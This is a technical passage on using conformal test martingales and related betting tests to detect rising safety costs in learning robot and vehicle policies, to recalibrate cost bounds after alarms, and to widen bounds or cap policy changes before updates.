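Betting only on high costs avoids alarms about improvements, but whether it is safe once a policy has improved depends on the reference.

With a fixed reference and the penalised bet, the operator restricts $\eta_t$ to values between 0 and 1. If the policy has improved or stayed the same, a new cost's average rank under the old policy's true cost distribution is at most 1/2. If the confidence band also holds, the penalty covers the sampling error, so the average payoff is at most 1 and Ville's inequality still limits false alarms. The argument requires only that, given the past, the next cost has an average rank of at most 1/2 under the old distribution, so the costs need not be exchangeable. The guarantee therefore holds even if the policy changes after every episode, in any way that depends on its past, as long as it never becomes worse than the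 original in this sense.

With a growing reference, the improved episodes join the comparison set, and the argument no longer holds. Suppose the mean cost falls by one standard deviation for 1,000 episodes and then returns to its old level. Half of the reference is now original calibration costs and half is improved costs. The next cost exceeds an original cost with probability 0.5 and an improved one with probability 0.76, so the average p-value is 0.63, and a fresh bet on high costs reaches 100 after about 50 episodes. The alarm is correct that exchangeability has failed, but the original cost bound still holds. Kuang and Xia's rank odds have the same weakness, because they also use the new episodes.

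Even with a fixed reference, a higher average rank doesn't necessarily mean more breaches. If every new cost falls between the old median and the bound, the p-values average 0.7 and the test raises an alarm, even though the policy no longer breaches the bound. The test can also miss an increase in breaches, which is worse. If an update makes 80% of episodes much milder, with an average p-value of 0.25, and pushes the other 20% above the bound, the breach rate doubles. But the average p-value falls to 0.39, so a straight-line bet on high costs loses money.

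An operator who cares mainly about the bound can bet directly on breaches. With 1,000 independent calibration episodes, the bound's true breach rate under the old policy is below about 11.6% for 95% of calibration sets. The operator can then test the null hypothesis that the breach rate is at most 11.6%, using bets that gain on each breach, lose on each safe episode, and are fair at a rate of exactly 11.6%. If the true rate, given the past, never exceeds 11.6%, these bets don't make money on average, however the policy learns. At an alarm threshold of 100, the total chance of a false alarm is at most about 6%, including the 5% chance of a calibration set for which the old policy's true rate is above 11.6%. Against the harmful update, a well-chosen bet needs about 19 episodes to raise an alarm, three more than if the old rate were known to be exactly 10%.

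### A fresh test for each version

The operator usually knows when each update took place, so they can start a new test with each version instead of allowing for a change at any moment. Each test compares that version's episodes with the original calibration set. The reference should contain only the calibration episodes and those of the version under test, so that an earlier version's bad episodes don't distort the comparison.

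If version $k$ receives an error budget of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$, its threshold is $k(k+1)/\alpha$. The budgets add up to $\alpha$ over an unlimited number of versions, because

$$\frac1{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac1{k+1},$$

and neighbouring terms cancel. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most $\alpha$, even though all the tests share one calibration set. For version 10 and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is 2,200.

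The higher threshold delays the alarm moderately. In the running example, a straight-line bet on high costs needs about 36 episodes to reach 2,200, compared with 14 to reach 20, the threshold for a single test at the same $\alpha$. The difference is about six extra breaches. For version 100, the threshold is 202,000 and the delay is about 57 episodes.

Separate tests fail when versions are short-lived. If updates come every five hours, the straight-line bet typically reaches about 90 in a version's 21 episodes, which exceeds version 1's threshold of 40 but not version 2's threshold of 120. The ideal tester would keep reaching the thresholds until about version 42.

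The operator can avoid this limit by continuing each test when the next version arrives. This is Liu and colleagues' method, except that tests start only at updates instead of at every episode. The operator starts betting a share $1/(k(k+1))$ of the capital at update $k$ and raises the alarm when the total capital reaches $1/\alpha$. This works with the penalised bet because all the shares are bet on ranks against the same fixed reference. A harmful change that persists through several updates then keeps adding evidence to the share that started when the change arrived.

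If the tenth update comes after 4,000 quiet episodes, its share is 1/110 instead of about 1/400,000, which saves roughly 30 episodes of growth in the running example. The saving shrinks as updates become more frequent. This schedule is also worse at handling changes between updates, such as a brake wearing out, so the operator should reserve part of the error budget for a monitor that can restart at any time.

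### When every episode changes the policy

When a policy updates after each episode, each version supplies only one observation, and a test confined to one version can multiply its capital by at most 1.5. The operator therefore has to pool episodes from many policies. An alarm can show that costs have risen since calibration, but not how dangerous the current policy is.

Suppose such a policy's mean cost rises by one standard deviation over 10,000 episodes, in equal steps. Evidence accumulates slowly at first, because the early episodes barely differ from the old ones. If the mean rises by $r$ standard deviations per episode, an ideal tester's log capital after $m$ episodes is about

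$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(ri)^2}{2}\approx\frac{r^2m^3}{6}.$$

With $r=0.0001$, it reaches $\ln 100$ after about 1,400 episodes. By then the mean has risen by only 0.14 standard deviations, but about 18 extra breaches have occurred, six times as many as with a sudden jump of one standard deviation.

A growing reference delays the alarm further because it takes in episodes from the drifting policy. By episode 1,400, these make up more than half of the reference. On average they show half of the rise in cost so far, so the cost of a new episode stands out less. With 1,000 calibration episodes and a linear bet that is always optimally sized, the alarm comes after about 1,770 episodes and 30 extra breaches. If the old distribution were known exactly, the same bet would raise the alarm after about 1,430 episodes and 19 extra breaches.

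Freezing the reference does not recover this loss if the bet must be penalised for the reference's sampling error. With 1,000 calibration episodes, the penalised bet raises the alarm only at around episode 2,800, after nearly 80 extra breaches. For a drift this slow, the growing reference is the better choice, despite its dilution. The frozen reference is better if the drift stops well before the alarm, because dilution then removes the rest of the growing reference's signal.

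An operator could also occasionally pause learning for a block of episodes. This gives the test a sample from one distribution but delays the policy's learning.

### Monitors beside robots and vehicles

No published experiment appears to have run a conformal test martingale, or any similar betting test, on the safety costs of a policy while it was learning. Several studies have run related monitors alongside controllers that had already been trained.

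In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) monitored a simulated car with an emergency brake. One neural network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning chose the braking force. The martingale used p-values that ranked each image's strangeness against 2,040 calibration images. In 92 of 200 episodes, the simulated rain became heavier than in the training data. The monitor detected all 92 and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108, depending on its settings. The mean delay was between 12 and 21 frames, or about 0.6 to 1 second. Cai and Koutsoukos tuned the thresholds for short delays, so these counts don't test a guarantee like Ville's inequality.

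In their second experiment, they painted misleading lines on a simulated road in 105 episodes. The monitor raised an alarm in every episode, but the car crashed in only 69, which shows that strange inputs don't always lead to harm.

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) looked for changes across episodes, using a simulated aircraft that repeatedly taxied down a runway. One monitor tracked the camera images and another the estimated position and heading errors, both with a threshold of 100. A conformal martingale took an average of 38 iterations to detect growing camera noise and 63 to detect a new airport. The paper's own martingale, which bets on whether a neural network can distinguish recent data from older data, took 15 and 22. On a floating robot in the laboratory, the conformal martingale took 32 and 58 iterations, and the paper's took 23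 and 18. Neither method raised a false alarm in these tests.

Hindy and colleagues also tested whether acting on alarms prevented crashes. In simulated lifetimes of 1,000 iterations, repairing the aircraft's system after each alarm led to no crashes. Making every repair on a fixed schedule led to an average of 3.5 to 5.6 crashes, because a fault that appeared just after scheduled maintenance could cause a crash before the next scheduled repair. These results support acting on alarms, but the monitors tracked images and estimates rather than safety costs.

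*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is closer in what it measures. It develops sequential tests for falling rewards, with statistics based on likelihood ratios and thresholds set by resampling past data. It does not use conformal p-values, and a fall in reward need not mean a rise in safety cost.

Many other monitors apply a conformal threshold within a single episode. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) aims at the same kind of limit. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) checks individual transitions of a trained agent. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*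 (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) switches a simulated car to a cautious controller when the car's predictions of a pedestrian's path become unreliable. Unlike a test that waits for complete episodes, these monitors can act before a collision. But they do not accumulate evidence across episodes, so they can miss a small, lasting rise in costs.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a betting test can reduce harm. A barrier certificate assigns each state of a robot a number that should not rise on average while the robot operates safely. The test bets on rises in this number and needs no calibration set. Cao and colleagues ran it alongside a pre-trained robot arm policy that turns images and verbal instructions into movements, and introduced faults such as rotated commands and an external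 force on the hand. The arm left its safe workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without intervention, and in 19 with the test set to lock the arm when it raised an alarm. The test raised no alarms in fault-free runs.

The number of exits depended heavily on the threshold. The 19 exits occurred with a threshold that rose from near 4 to 10, which had a proven false alarm limit of about 27% per episode. A constant threshold of 10 lowered that limit to 10% but allowed 40 exits. A threshold that started much higher and fell to 10 allowed 65. In some runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. Stopping the arm also didn't help it complete more tasks, since it finished 12 of the 180 without the stop and 10 with it.

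Cao and colleagues then used the recorded runs to correct the policy's actions. The updated policy left the workspace in one of 180 faulty runs and completed 101 tasks. The policy was updated only once, between two sets of episodes, and stayed fixed within each episode. Their test restarts with every episode, so evidence doesn't carry over. If an operator needs an overall error limit, they suggest dividing the error budget among episodes. They leave the extension to safe reinforcement learning for future work.

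## Recalibrating after an alarm

After an alarm, the operator has good reason to distrust the old cost bound and usually wants a new one. The guarantee for the next episode depends on whether it runs before the change, between the change and the alarm, or under a new bound.

### Coverage while no alarm has sounded

An operator who halts the policy at the first alarm uses the bound only in episodes that follow a quiet record. In principle this selection could spoil the bound's coverage. With a growing reference it does not, as long as the operator also recomputes the bound after every episode. Let $B_t$ be the $k$-th smallest of the first $t$ costs, with $k=\lceil (t+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. If there are no ties, the next cost exceeds $B_t$ exactly when $P_{t+1}>k/(t+1)$. Whether an alarm has sounded by then depends only on $P_1,\dots,P_t$. Under exchangeability the p-values are independent, the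 same fact on which Vovk and colleagues base their martingales, so

$$\Pr(C_{t+1}\le B_t\mid \text{no alarm by episode } t)=\frac{k}{t+1}\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The equation also holds given a false alarm, so a false alarm does no damage to the bound.

Many operators will keep the original bound instead of recomputing it. Whether a breach occurs then depends only on how the new cost ranks among the calibration costs, which $P_{t+1}$ does not determine. A fixed reference has the same problem because its p-values are dependent, as Kuang and Xia stress. A cruder argument still limits the breach rate given no earlier alarm. The probability of a breach without an earlier alarm is at most $\alpha$, so the conditional rate is at most $\alpha$ divided by the probability of no alarm. For a 90% bound and a test with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the limit is 0.1/0.99, or about 10.1%.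 For CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm within 5,000 episodes is only proven to be at most 50%, so the limit is 20%.

These guarantees assume that nothing has changed, so none of them holds from the first episode after a harmful update until the alarm. In the running example, the breach rate is already 39% while the capital is still close to 1, and a smaller change may never set off an alarm. Recomputing the bound before the alarm barely helps, because 27 new episodes make up less than 3% of a reference set with 1,000 old ones.

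### How many new episodes a bound needs

Suppose the operator freezes the policy after the alarm and collects $n$ fresh episodes. The new bound is finite only if $k\le n$, which requires $n\ge 1/\alpha-1$, or at least 9 episodes for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. If the frozen policy's episodes are exchangeable, the bound has its usual guarantee, whatever led to the alarm.

The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, and with so few episodes the sets differ a great deal. Let $F$ be the distribution function of the frozen policy's costs, and suppose the costs are independent and continuous. Then each $F(C_i)$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The true coverage of the bound is $F(C_{(k)})$, the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) derives its distribution,

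$$\text{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k),$$

with mean $k/(n+1)$. The average guarantee fixes only the mean, and, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) puts it, the lower tail controls how often a bad set turns up.

With 19 episodes and a 95% target, the bound is the highest of the 19 costs. Its true coverage is distributed as the largest of 19 independent uniform numbers, so it is below $x$ with probability $x^{19}$. Setting this to 0.1 gives $x=0.886$. So one time in ten, true coverage is below about 89%, and the breach rate is more than twice the 5% the operator intended.

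Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, argue that small data sets call for a guarantee about the one predictor the user actually has. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) inverts the beta distribution to find how many calibration runs such a guarantee needs. The last column below does this for 90% confidence, again with the highest cost as the bound:

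| Target coverage | Fewest episodes for a finite bound | One set that size in ten has true coverage below | Fewest episodes for 90% confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 77% | 22 |
| 95% | 19 | 89% | 45 |
| 99% | 99 | 97.7% | 230 |

At 100 episodes a day, 45 episodes take about half a day and 230 take more than two days.

These are counts of independent episodes. If the operator collects all 19 from one robot on one afternoon, the episodes share the robot's faults and the weather. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) notes that neither the rank guarantee nor the beta distribution follows when the user pools data from independent clusters whose members are dependent. The number of robots and days then matters more than the number of episodes.

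The operator can reduce the effect of bad luck by adding each further episode of the frozen policy to the new calibration set. Breaches are then independent, by the p-value argument above. With a fixed calibration set of 19 episodes and a 95% target, the number of breaches in the next 100 episodes averages 5, with a standard deviation of about 5. Updating the bound after every episode cuts the standard deviation to about 2.

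After recalibration, a bound may be valid but still too high to accept. In the running example, an accurate 90% bound for the new policy is 2.28, up from 1.28. A bound calibrated on nine episodes would average about 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Recalibration corrects the bound, but the new policy is still more dangerous than the old one, and the operator has to decide separately whether to run it.

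### The temptation to reuse earlier episodes

In the running example, the new policy has typically run for about 27 episodes when the Simple Jumper raises its alarm. That is enough for a 95% bound, so waiting for 19 more episodes looks wasteful, particularly when each one carries a higher risk.

The operator does not know that only the last 27 episodes come from the new policy. If they overestimate and calibrate on the last 100 episodes, 73 of these come from the old, safer policy. The 90% bound is then about 1.69, and the new policy exceeds it in about 25% of episodes. An operator with a record of updates can make a better guess, but only if an update caused the change.

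An operator who knew exactly when the change happened would still have a second problem, because the alarm determines where the segment of episodes ends. Saha and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* that the episodes after a change are exchangeable if the segment ends at a fixed time, but not if it ends at an alarm. For example, if a detector stops at the first cost above some limit, the last cost in the segment is always the highest, so the costs are not exchangeable. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which a data-dependent rule picks the calibration points. Depending on the rule, those points may not be exchangeable with the new one, and some existing rules fail to give the intended coverage.

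A test that bets on high costs tends to raise its alarm after a run of unusually high costs, so the selection probably makes the bound too high, which errs on the side of caution. After an improvement, a two-sided test raises its alarm following a run of unusually low costs, and a bound computed from that run is too low.

 The safe course is to calibrate only on episodes that ran after the alarm.

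### Finding when the change happened

Locating the change is still useful to the operator. It may identify the update to withdraw, and it shows which earlier episodes are suitable for retraining the policy. A little selection bias does less harm in retraining than in a guarantee.

CUSUM also estimates when the change began, without extra computation, because its ratio of present to past capital is largest where the past capital was lowest. In the earlier example, where the capital ran 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, the estimated start of the change is the third episode.

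In *Optimal Training of the Online Newton Algorithm based on Conformal CUSUM*, Grava and Vrins (2026) use this estimate to choose training data. Their linear model learns from every observation. When CUSUM raises an alarm, they refit the model to the data between the estimated change and the alarm, then resume updating it. In 500 simulations with one abrupt change halfway through 2,000 observations, the method's mean squared error after the change was 1.20, compared with 0.62 for a version reset at the true time of the change, 1.47 for the best of the other methods, and 74 for the same learner without a detector. Grava and Vrins tuned all the methods on streams with the same kind of change, and they measured prediction error, not coverage. They also acknowledge that updating the model makes its scores non-exchangeable, so the test's false-alarm guarantee does not strictly apply.

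The estimate has no margin of error. Vovk and colleagues suggested running a martingale backwards from recent data until it detects a loss of exchangeability, but did not develop the idea. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) builds confidence sets for the time of the change that work after any detector, but it makes assumptions about the old distribution. Saha and Ramdas's 2026 method drops those assumptions and runs martingales both forwards and backwards.

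For each candidate date $t$ up to the alarm, the method tests whether the change happened at $t$. One martingale starts at $t$ and runs forward to the alarm. If the change came later, this stretch contains episodes from both before and after it, and the martingale's capital tends to grow. A second martingale starts just before $t$ and runs backward, and its capital tends to grow if the change came earlier. The method discards $t$ if either capital exceeds $1/(\alpha r_t)$, where $r_t$ is the probability that the detector would raise no alarm before episode $t$ if nothing had changed.

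The factor $r_t$ accounts for the operator asking this question only after an alarm. By Ville's inequality, each martingale wrongly excludes the true date $T$ with probability at most $\alpha r_T$. The probability of no false alarm before $T$ is $r_T$, so conditioning on that event raises the bound to at most $\alpha$. Since there are two martingales, the set contains the true date with probability at least $1-2\alpha$, given that the alarm came after the change. If the detector uses conformal p-values, the operator can estimate $r_t$ by feeding it uniform random numbers in place of the p-values.

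Saha and Ramdas tested the method on images of handwritten digits that switched from threes to sevens at the 400th image. The 90% confidence set for the changepoint covered images 395 to 400. When the change was smaller, from 20% sevens to 80%, the set covered images 396 to 407. In another test, 399 white wines were followed by reds, and the scores were absolute prediction errors. Using the forward martingale alone, they could conclude with 90% confidence that the first 386 wines were white. These are large changes, and smaller ones would give wider sets. But when each policy version runs for 21 episodes, a set of a dozen episodes narrows the change to one or two versions.

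The backward martingale requires exchangeability only before the change, so it suits a policy that keeps drifting afterwards. Data after the latest change date it retains are, with high confidence, from after the change. Saha and Ramdas suggest using such data to retrain or recalibrate. This seems right for retraining, but it only partly solves the problem for a conformal bound, because the alarm still determined where the data end.

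### A bound that restarts after each detected drift

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, combine detection and recalibration in one algorithm, DriftOCP, and prove how well it can work. It does not use a martingale. It counts breaches of the current bound and throws away the old calibration data when the count goes wrong:

1. Divide the episodes into rounds of 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on, each three times as long as the last.
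2. Use one bound throughout each round, computed from the costs in the previous round.
3. After each episode, look at every block of episodes that starts within the current round and ends now. For a block of $L$ episodes with $b$ breaches, compute $|b-\alpha L|/\sqrt L$.
4. If this exceeds a threshold $\sigma$ for any block, return to a round of three episodes, keeping the old bound for those three.

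The algorithm checks every starting point because errors can cancel. If the breach rate is too low for a while and then too high, the total since the start of the round may look normal even though the most recent block has too many breaches.

After a restart, every new bound comes from episodes that ran after the alarm, so the algorithm avoids the reuse problem. But it chooses the bound whose breach count in the previous round is closest to the target, without the small-sample correction of the standard conformal bound. Taking the lowest such bound with a 90% target, average coverage in a stable environment works out as follows:

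| Episodes after the restart | Episodes behind the bound | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4–12 | 3 | 75% |
| 13–39 | 9 | 80% |
| 40–120 | 27 | 86% |
| 121–363 | 81 | 89% |

An operator who needs 90% coverage in each of these episodes should instead use the conformal rank, which gives an infinite bound until nine episodes have been collected.

Liang and colleagues judge an algorithm by its regret, the total gap between actual and intended coverage. If $q_t$ is the bound for episode $t$, then

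$$\text{regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\,\Bigl|\Pr(C_t\le q_t\mid \text{past})-(1-\alpha)\Bigr| .$$

The absolute value stops good and bad episodes from cancelling out. Suppose an algorithm ignores the data and issues an infinite bound in 90% of episodes and an impossibly low one in the other 10%. Its long-run coverage is exactly 90%, but each episode has either 100% or 0% coverage, so the average gap from 90% is 18 percentage points. However, regret penalizes a bound that is too cautious as severely as one that is too lax, and few safety engineers would weigh the two equally.

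If the cost distribution changes abruptly $N$ times in $T$ episodes, the regret of DriftOCP is at most of order $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, up to logarithmic factors. This rate arises because a bound computed from $m$ episodes has a typical error of about $1/\sqrt m$, and these errors add up to about $\sqrt L$ over a stable stretch of length $L$. With $N+1$ stretches of equal length, the total is $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$.

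For gradual drift, let $V$ be the sum of the largest gaps between successive distribution functions. The regret is then at most of the order

$$\sqrt T+V^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

Here a longer calibration window reduces sampling error, about $1/\sqrt m$, but includes more outdated episodes, which adds an error of about $mV/T$. The two errors balance when $m$ is about $(T/V)^{2/3}$. If the mean cost in the running example rises by one standard deviation over 10,000 episodes, $V$ is about 0.4 and the best window is roughly 850 episodes.

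Liang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that sets its bound from past scores can beat these rates in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. This limits how well any such recalibration scheme can maintain coverage for a policy that changes often. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates allow an average coverage gap of about 2 percentage points over 10,000 episodes with three abrupt changes. If the distribution changes every 21 episodes, the gap grows to about 22 points, which is too large for a nominal 90% bound to be of much use.

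The detection delay also depends on the constant $\sigma$, which the theorem sets to $24\sqrt{\ln(4\tau)}$ for a round that starts at episode $\tau$. For the round that starts at episode 1,093, $\sigma$ is about 70, and even a policy that breached its bound in every episode would need about 6,000 episodes to trigger the detector. The round lasts only 2,187 episodes, so the scheduled renewal would come first. The experiments used $\sigma=4$. With that setting, the detector would take about 190 episodes to detect the harmful update in the running example, compared with 27 for the Simple Jumper. A conformal test martingale could replace the breach counter, but the regret theorem would then need a new proof.

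The experiments used simulated regression data and a random forest trained beforehand on 500 observations. There were four settings, each lasting 10,000 steps: the noise jumped twice, the mean drifted, the noise grew steadily, or nothing changed. The experiments compared DriftOCP with adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the bound slightly after every observation and needs no alarm. Larger adjustments worked well when the noise jumped but made the bound erratic in stable periods, and smaller ones did the reverse. DriftOCP had about the same regret as the best-tuned version in each setting, without needing advance information about the setting.

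A second algorithm, DriftOCP-full, lets the prediction model learn during the test. It requires that replacing one of $m$ training points changes any prediction by no more than a constant divided by $m$. The proof allows the model to depend on the order of its training data, so it covers learners such as online gradient descent. In simulated regressions with two abrupt changes, the learning model gave narrower intervals than a fixed one and kept its coverage close to 90%.

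Liang and colleagues assume that the observations are independent, though their distribution may drift. This assumption can hold for a model that predicts house prices, because what it learns doesn't affect the next house. It fails at the first update of a policy that learns from its own costs, because the distribution of the next cost then depends on earlier ones. The proofs also don't cover a planner that drives differently because the bound has moved. Liang and colleagues leave dependent data for future work. Splitting the fleet into separate training and monitoring groups, as described for WATCH, can make the assumption hold if successive episodes are otherwise independent.

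### Falling back on a known safe policy

The system needs a fallback policy while the operator collects new episodes. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, give an early example of a fallback triggered by a conformal method. They trained two policies for a simulated car on a four-lane highway with 50 other vehicles. One learned only to avoid collisions, and the other was also rewarded for speed. A network predicted how close the nearest vehicle would be three steps later, and an online conformal method tracked the size of the network's errors. When the prediction plus the error margin indicated danger, the car switched to the cautious policy.

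Training used speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second. In the tests, a drive ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision:

| Top speed allowed in the test (m/s) | Fast policy: duration, mean speed | Switching policy: duration, mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33.6 s, 29.0 m/s | 38.7 s, 24.2 m/s |
| 40 | 19.4 s, 35.1 m/s | 37.8 s, 23.9 m/s |
| 50 | 13.3 s, 36.0 m/s | 34.9 s, 25.3 m/s |

A third policy, which received the error margin as an input and had to learn how to use it, lasted only 25 and 20 seconds at the two higher limits. A simple rule for switching worked better than this learned response.

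The theory behind the switch is weaker than the results might suggest. Huang and colleagues assume that the policy is "eventually safe", meaning that the error rate falls below the target once the error margin has stayed high for long enough. From this they derive a limit on the long-run average of prediction errors, which does not bound collisions or guarantee anything about the next drive. Their car also switches within a drive, whereas an operator who responds to a martingale switches between episodes.

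For that operator, the obvious fallback is the old frozen policy, whose original bound is still valid if the environment has not changed. If a worn brake or a wet winter set off the alarm, the change affects the old policy too, and its bound may no longer hold. The old policy therefore needs its own monitor, which compares its new episodes with the original calibration set. A special cautious policy also needs calibration episodes, which the operator should collect before an emergency.

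While the fallback runs, it produces no calibration episodes for the new policy. The operator could collect some by giving the new policy a randomly chosen tenth of the episodes. At 100 episodes a day, collecting 19 would take about two days and collecting 99 about ten. The choice has to be random because a bound calibrated on easy routes does not carry over to hard ones. In the running example, the new policy would breach the old bound five or six more times than the old policy over 19 episodes, and about 29 more times over 99. If the update is plainly harmful, withdrawing it makes more sense than measuring the harm precisely. Recalibration is more useful when the environment has changed permanently, or when the new policy's benefits justify its higher costs.

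### Freezing the policy or letting it learn

If the policy stays frozen after recalibration and the environment is stable, the ordinary conformal guarantee holds again in full, whatever happened before the alarm, because the new calibration episodes and the next episode are exchangeable given that history. The new monitor is weak, however, because its growing reference starts with only 19 episodes, and episodes from after a change quickly dilute it. If the mean cost rose by half a standard deviation immediately after recalibration, the best straight-line bet would typically multiply the capital only about ninefold. Reaching a threshold of 100 would typically require a starting reference of about 40 episodes.

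If the policy resumes learning at once, the new bound is based on a policy that is no longer running. If the distribution functions of the frozen and updated policies' costs differ by at most $d$ at any point, and the update did not use the calibration episodes, the next episode breaches the bound with probability at most $\alpha+d$. For a drift of one standard deviation over 10,000 episodes, $d$ is only about 0.004 after 100 episodes of learning, but for a sudden jump of the same size it is 0.38. An operator who trains a neural network rarely knows $d$ before the update, and an alarm comes too late to provide it.

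Recalibrating also changes the behavior of a planner that takes the bound as an input, even if the planner's parameters stay fixed. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that updated safety margins may void the guarantee in this way.

How long an operator can use a recalibrated bound depends on how long each version of the policy runs. With an update every five hours, a version completes about 21 episodes, so an operator who uses 19 of them to calibrate a 95% bound can apply it only to the last two. With one update a week, a version completes 700 episodes, and calibrating on 45 of them takes about 6% of the total. Training can continue offline in the meantime.

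## Adjusting the bound or the policy before each update

An alarm comes only after some harm has been done. In the running example, about eight extra breaches occur before the Simple Jumper raises an alarm, and the operator then has to collect fresh calibration episodes. But an operator who is about to install an update already knows that the policy will change, and often by how much. They can act beforehand, either by raising the bound to allow for the change or by restraining the new policy until its estimated risk is acceptable.

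### Widening the bound by the size of the change

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues plan a car's path past a pedestrian whose reactions they do not know. In each round, the car follows one plan for many episodes, and each episode's score is the largest distance between the pedestrian's actual and predicted positions. A conformal calculation turns the scores into a radius $q$ around the predicted positions that covers the pedestrian's whole path in at least 90% of episodes under that plan. The next plan must stay at least the required separation plus a radius away from the predicted path, so a smaller radius allows a more direct route.

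The radius $q$ may be too small for the next plan, because the pedestrian will react to it differently. The method therefore assumes a limit on that reaction. Let $u_t$ and $u'_t$ be the car's control inputs at step $t$ under the old and new plans. If the pedestrian has the same intentions in both cases, the two walking paths never differ by more than $K\max_t\lVert u'_t-u_t\rVert$, where $K$ is the sensitivity constant. No episode's score can rise by more than this, so a safe radius for the new plan is

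$$r'=q+K\max_t\lVert u'_t-u_t\rVert .$$

The argument compares each episode with its own counterpart under the new plan, so the operator can study all the calibration data before choosing that plan. If the planner can find a plan that respects the wider radius, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration episodes, that plan violates the safety constraint in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes.

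To obtain this guarantee, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compute $q$ at the stricter failure rate $\alpha-\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 episodes, the rate is 6.1%, so $q$ is the 939th smallest score. The formula requires at least 150 episodes per round. With the exact beta distribution, 29 would be enough, but a policy completes only 21 episodes between updates five hours apart. The chance of a bad calibration set adds up over rounds, so an operator who wants to limit it for the whole deployment has to divide $\delta$ among the rounds.

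There is a circularity here, since the radius depends on the new plan and the new plan depends on the radius. The planner can try one radius after another until the two agree. A quicker solution assumes that the plan changes by at most $L$ per unit of radius. With $\kappa=KL$ and a current radius $r$ larger than $q$, the new radius is

$$r'=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

In an experiment with simulated quadcopters, $r$ was 8 metres, $q$ was 1.31 metres and $\kappa$ was 0.6, which gave a new radius of 3.82 metres. The radius shrinks over several rounds instead of dropping to 1.31 metres at once.

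### Where the sensitivity constant comes from

One can calculate $K$ from limits on how strongly each agent's next position depends on the current positions and control inputs. These effects compound at each step, so $K$ can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. For the simulated car and pedestrian's 50-step episodes, a rough calculation gives a $K$ of about 190, even assuming that the two always stay 0.8 metres apart. Changing the car's speed by 0.1 metres per second would then add 19 metres to the radius, which settled at 0.78 in the experiment.

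Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the calculated constant can be far too cautious, and suggest estimating it by running plans for a grid of radii and taking the steepest change between any two. Under further assumptions, the probability that the estimate is too low has a known upper bound, which the operator has to subtract from the overall guarantee's confidence $1-\delta$. These runs are easy in a simulator, but on a real street nobody can replay the same pedestrian with the same intentions, and the grid includes small radii that the method has not yet shown to be safe.

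The car experiment shows why some allowance is necessary. With 1,000 episodes per round, the widened radius covered the pedestrian's path in about 90% or more of episodes in every round. When the planner used the latest $q$ without widening it, coverage fell to near zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had settled. The car had at first stayed far from the pedestrian, who hardly reacted, so $q$ was small. The car then drove much closer, and the pedestrian moved aside by more than $q$.

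In the quadcopter experiment, the widened radius fell to about one metre within five rounds, and the reward rose from 1.6 to 2.68. The experiment is weaker evidence about safety because the other five quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so no method caused one.

If the operator in the running example knew that the update could raise an episode's cost by at most 1, they could raise the bound from 1.28 to 2.28 before the first new episode and avoid the extra breaches. If they assumed a limit of 10 instead, ten times too large, the bound would be 11.28, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

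### Capping the change in the policy

Prinster and colleagues keep the safety requirement fixed and adjust the policy. Their method, conformal policy control, needs a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose average loss is within the tolerance $\alpha$, and an optimised policy $\pi_1$ that nobody has tested. It limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action $a$ in any context $x$:

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\bigl(\pi_1(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\bigr).$$

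A very low cap $\beta$ gives the safe policy and a very high one gives the optimised policy.

The delivery robot's new policy would raise the share of direct routes from 20% to 80% and the breach rate from 10% to 25%. If the operator tolerates a breach rate of 15%, the right cap is 2/3, which gives 40% direct routes. The robot can apply the cap by rejection sampling. It draws a route from the new policy, accepts every roundabout route and each direct route with probability 1/6, and draws again after a rejection. This takes three draws on average.

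The operator doesn't know these breach rates in advance, so the method estimates them from the safe policy's record:

1. Start with a cap so low that the capped policy is the safe policy.
2. Reweight each recorded loss by how much more or less likely the capped policy makes the action behind it.
3. Add an imaginary episode with the worst possible loss and the largest weight that any action could have.
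4. If the weighted average is within the tolerance, raise the cap and repeat. Otherwise, keep the last cap that passed.

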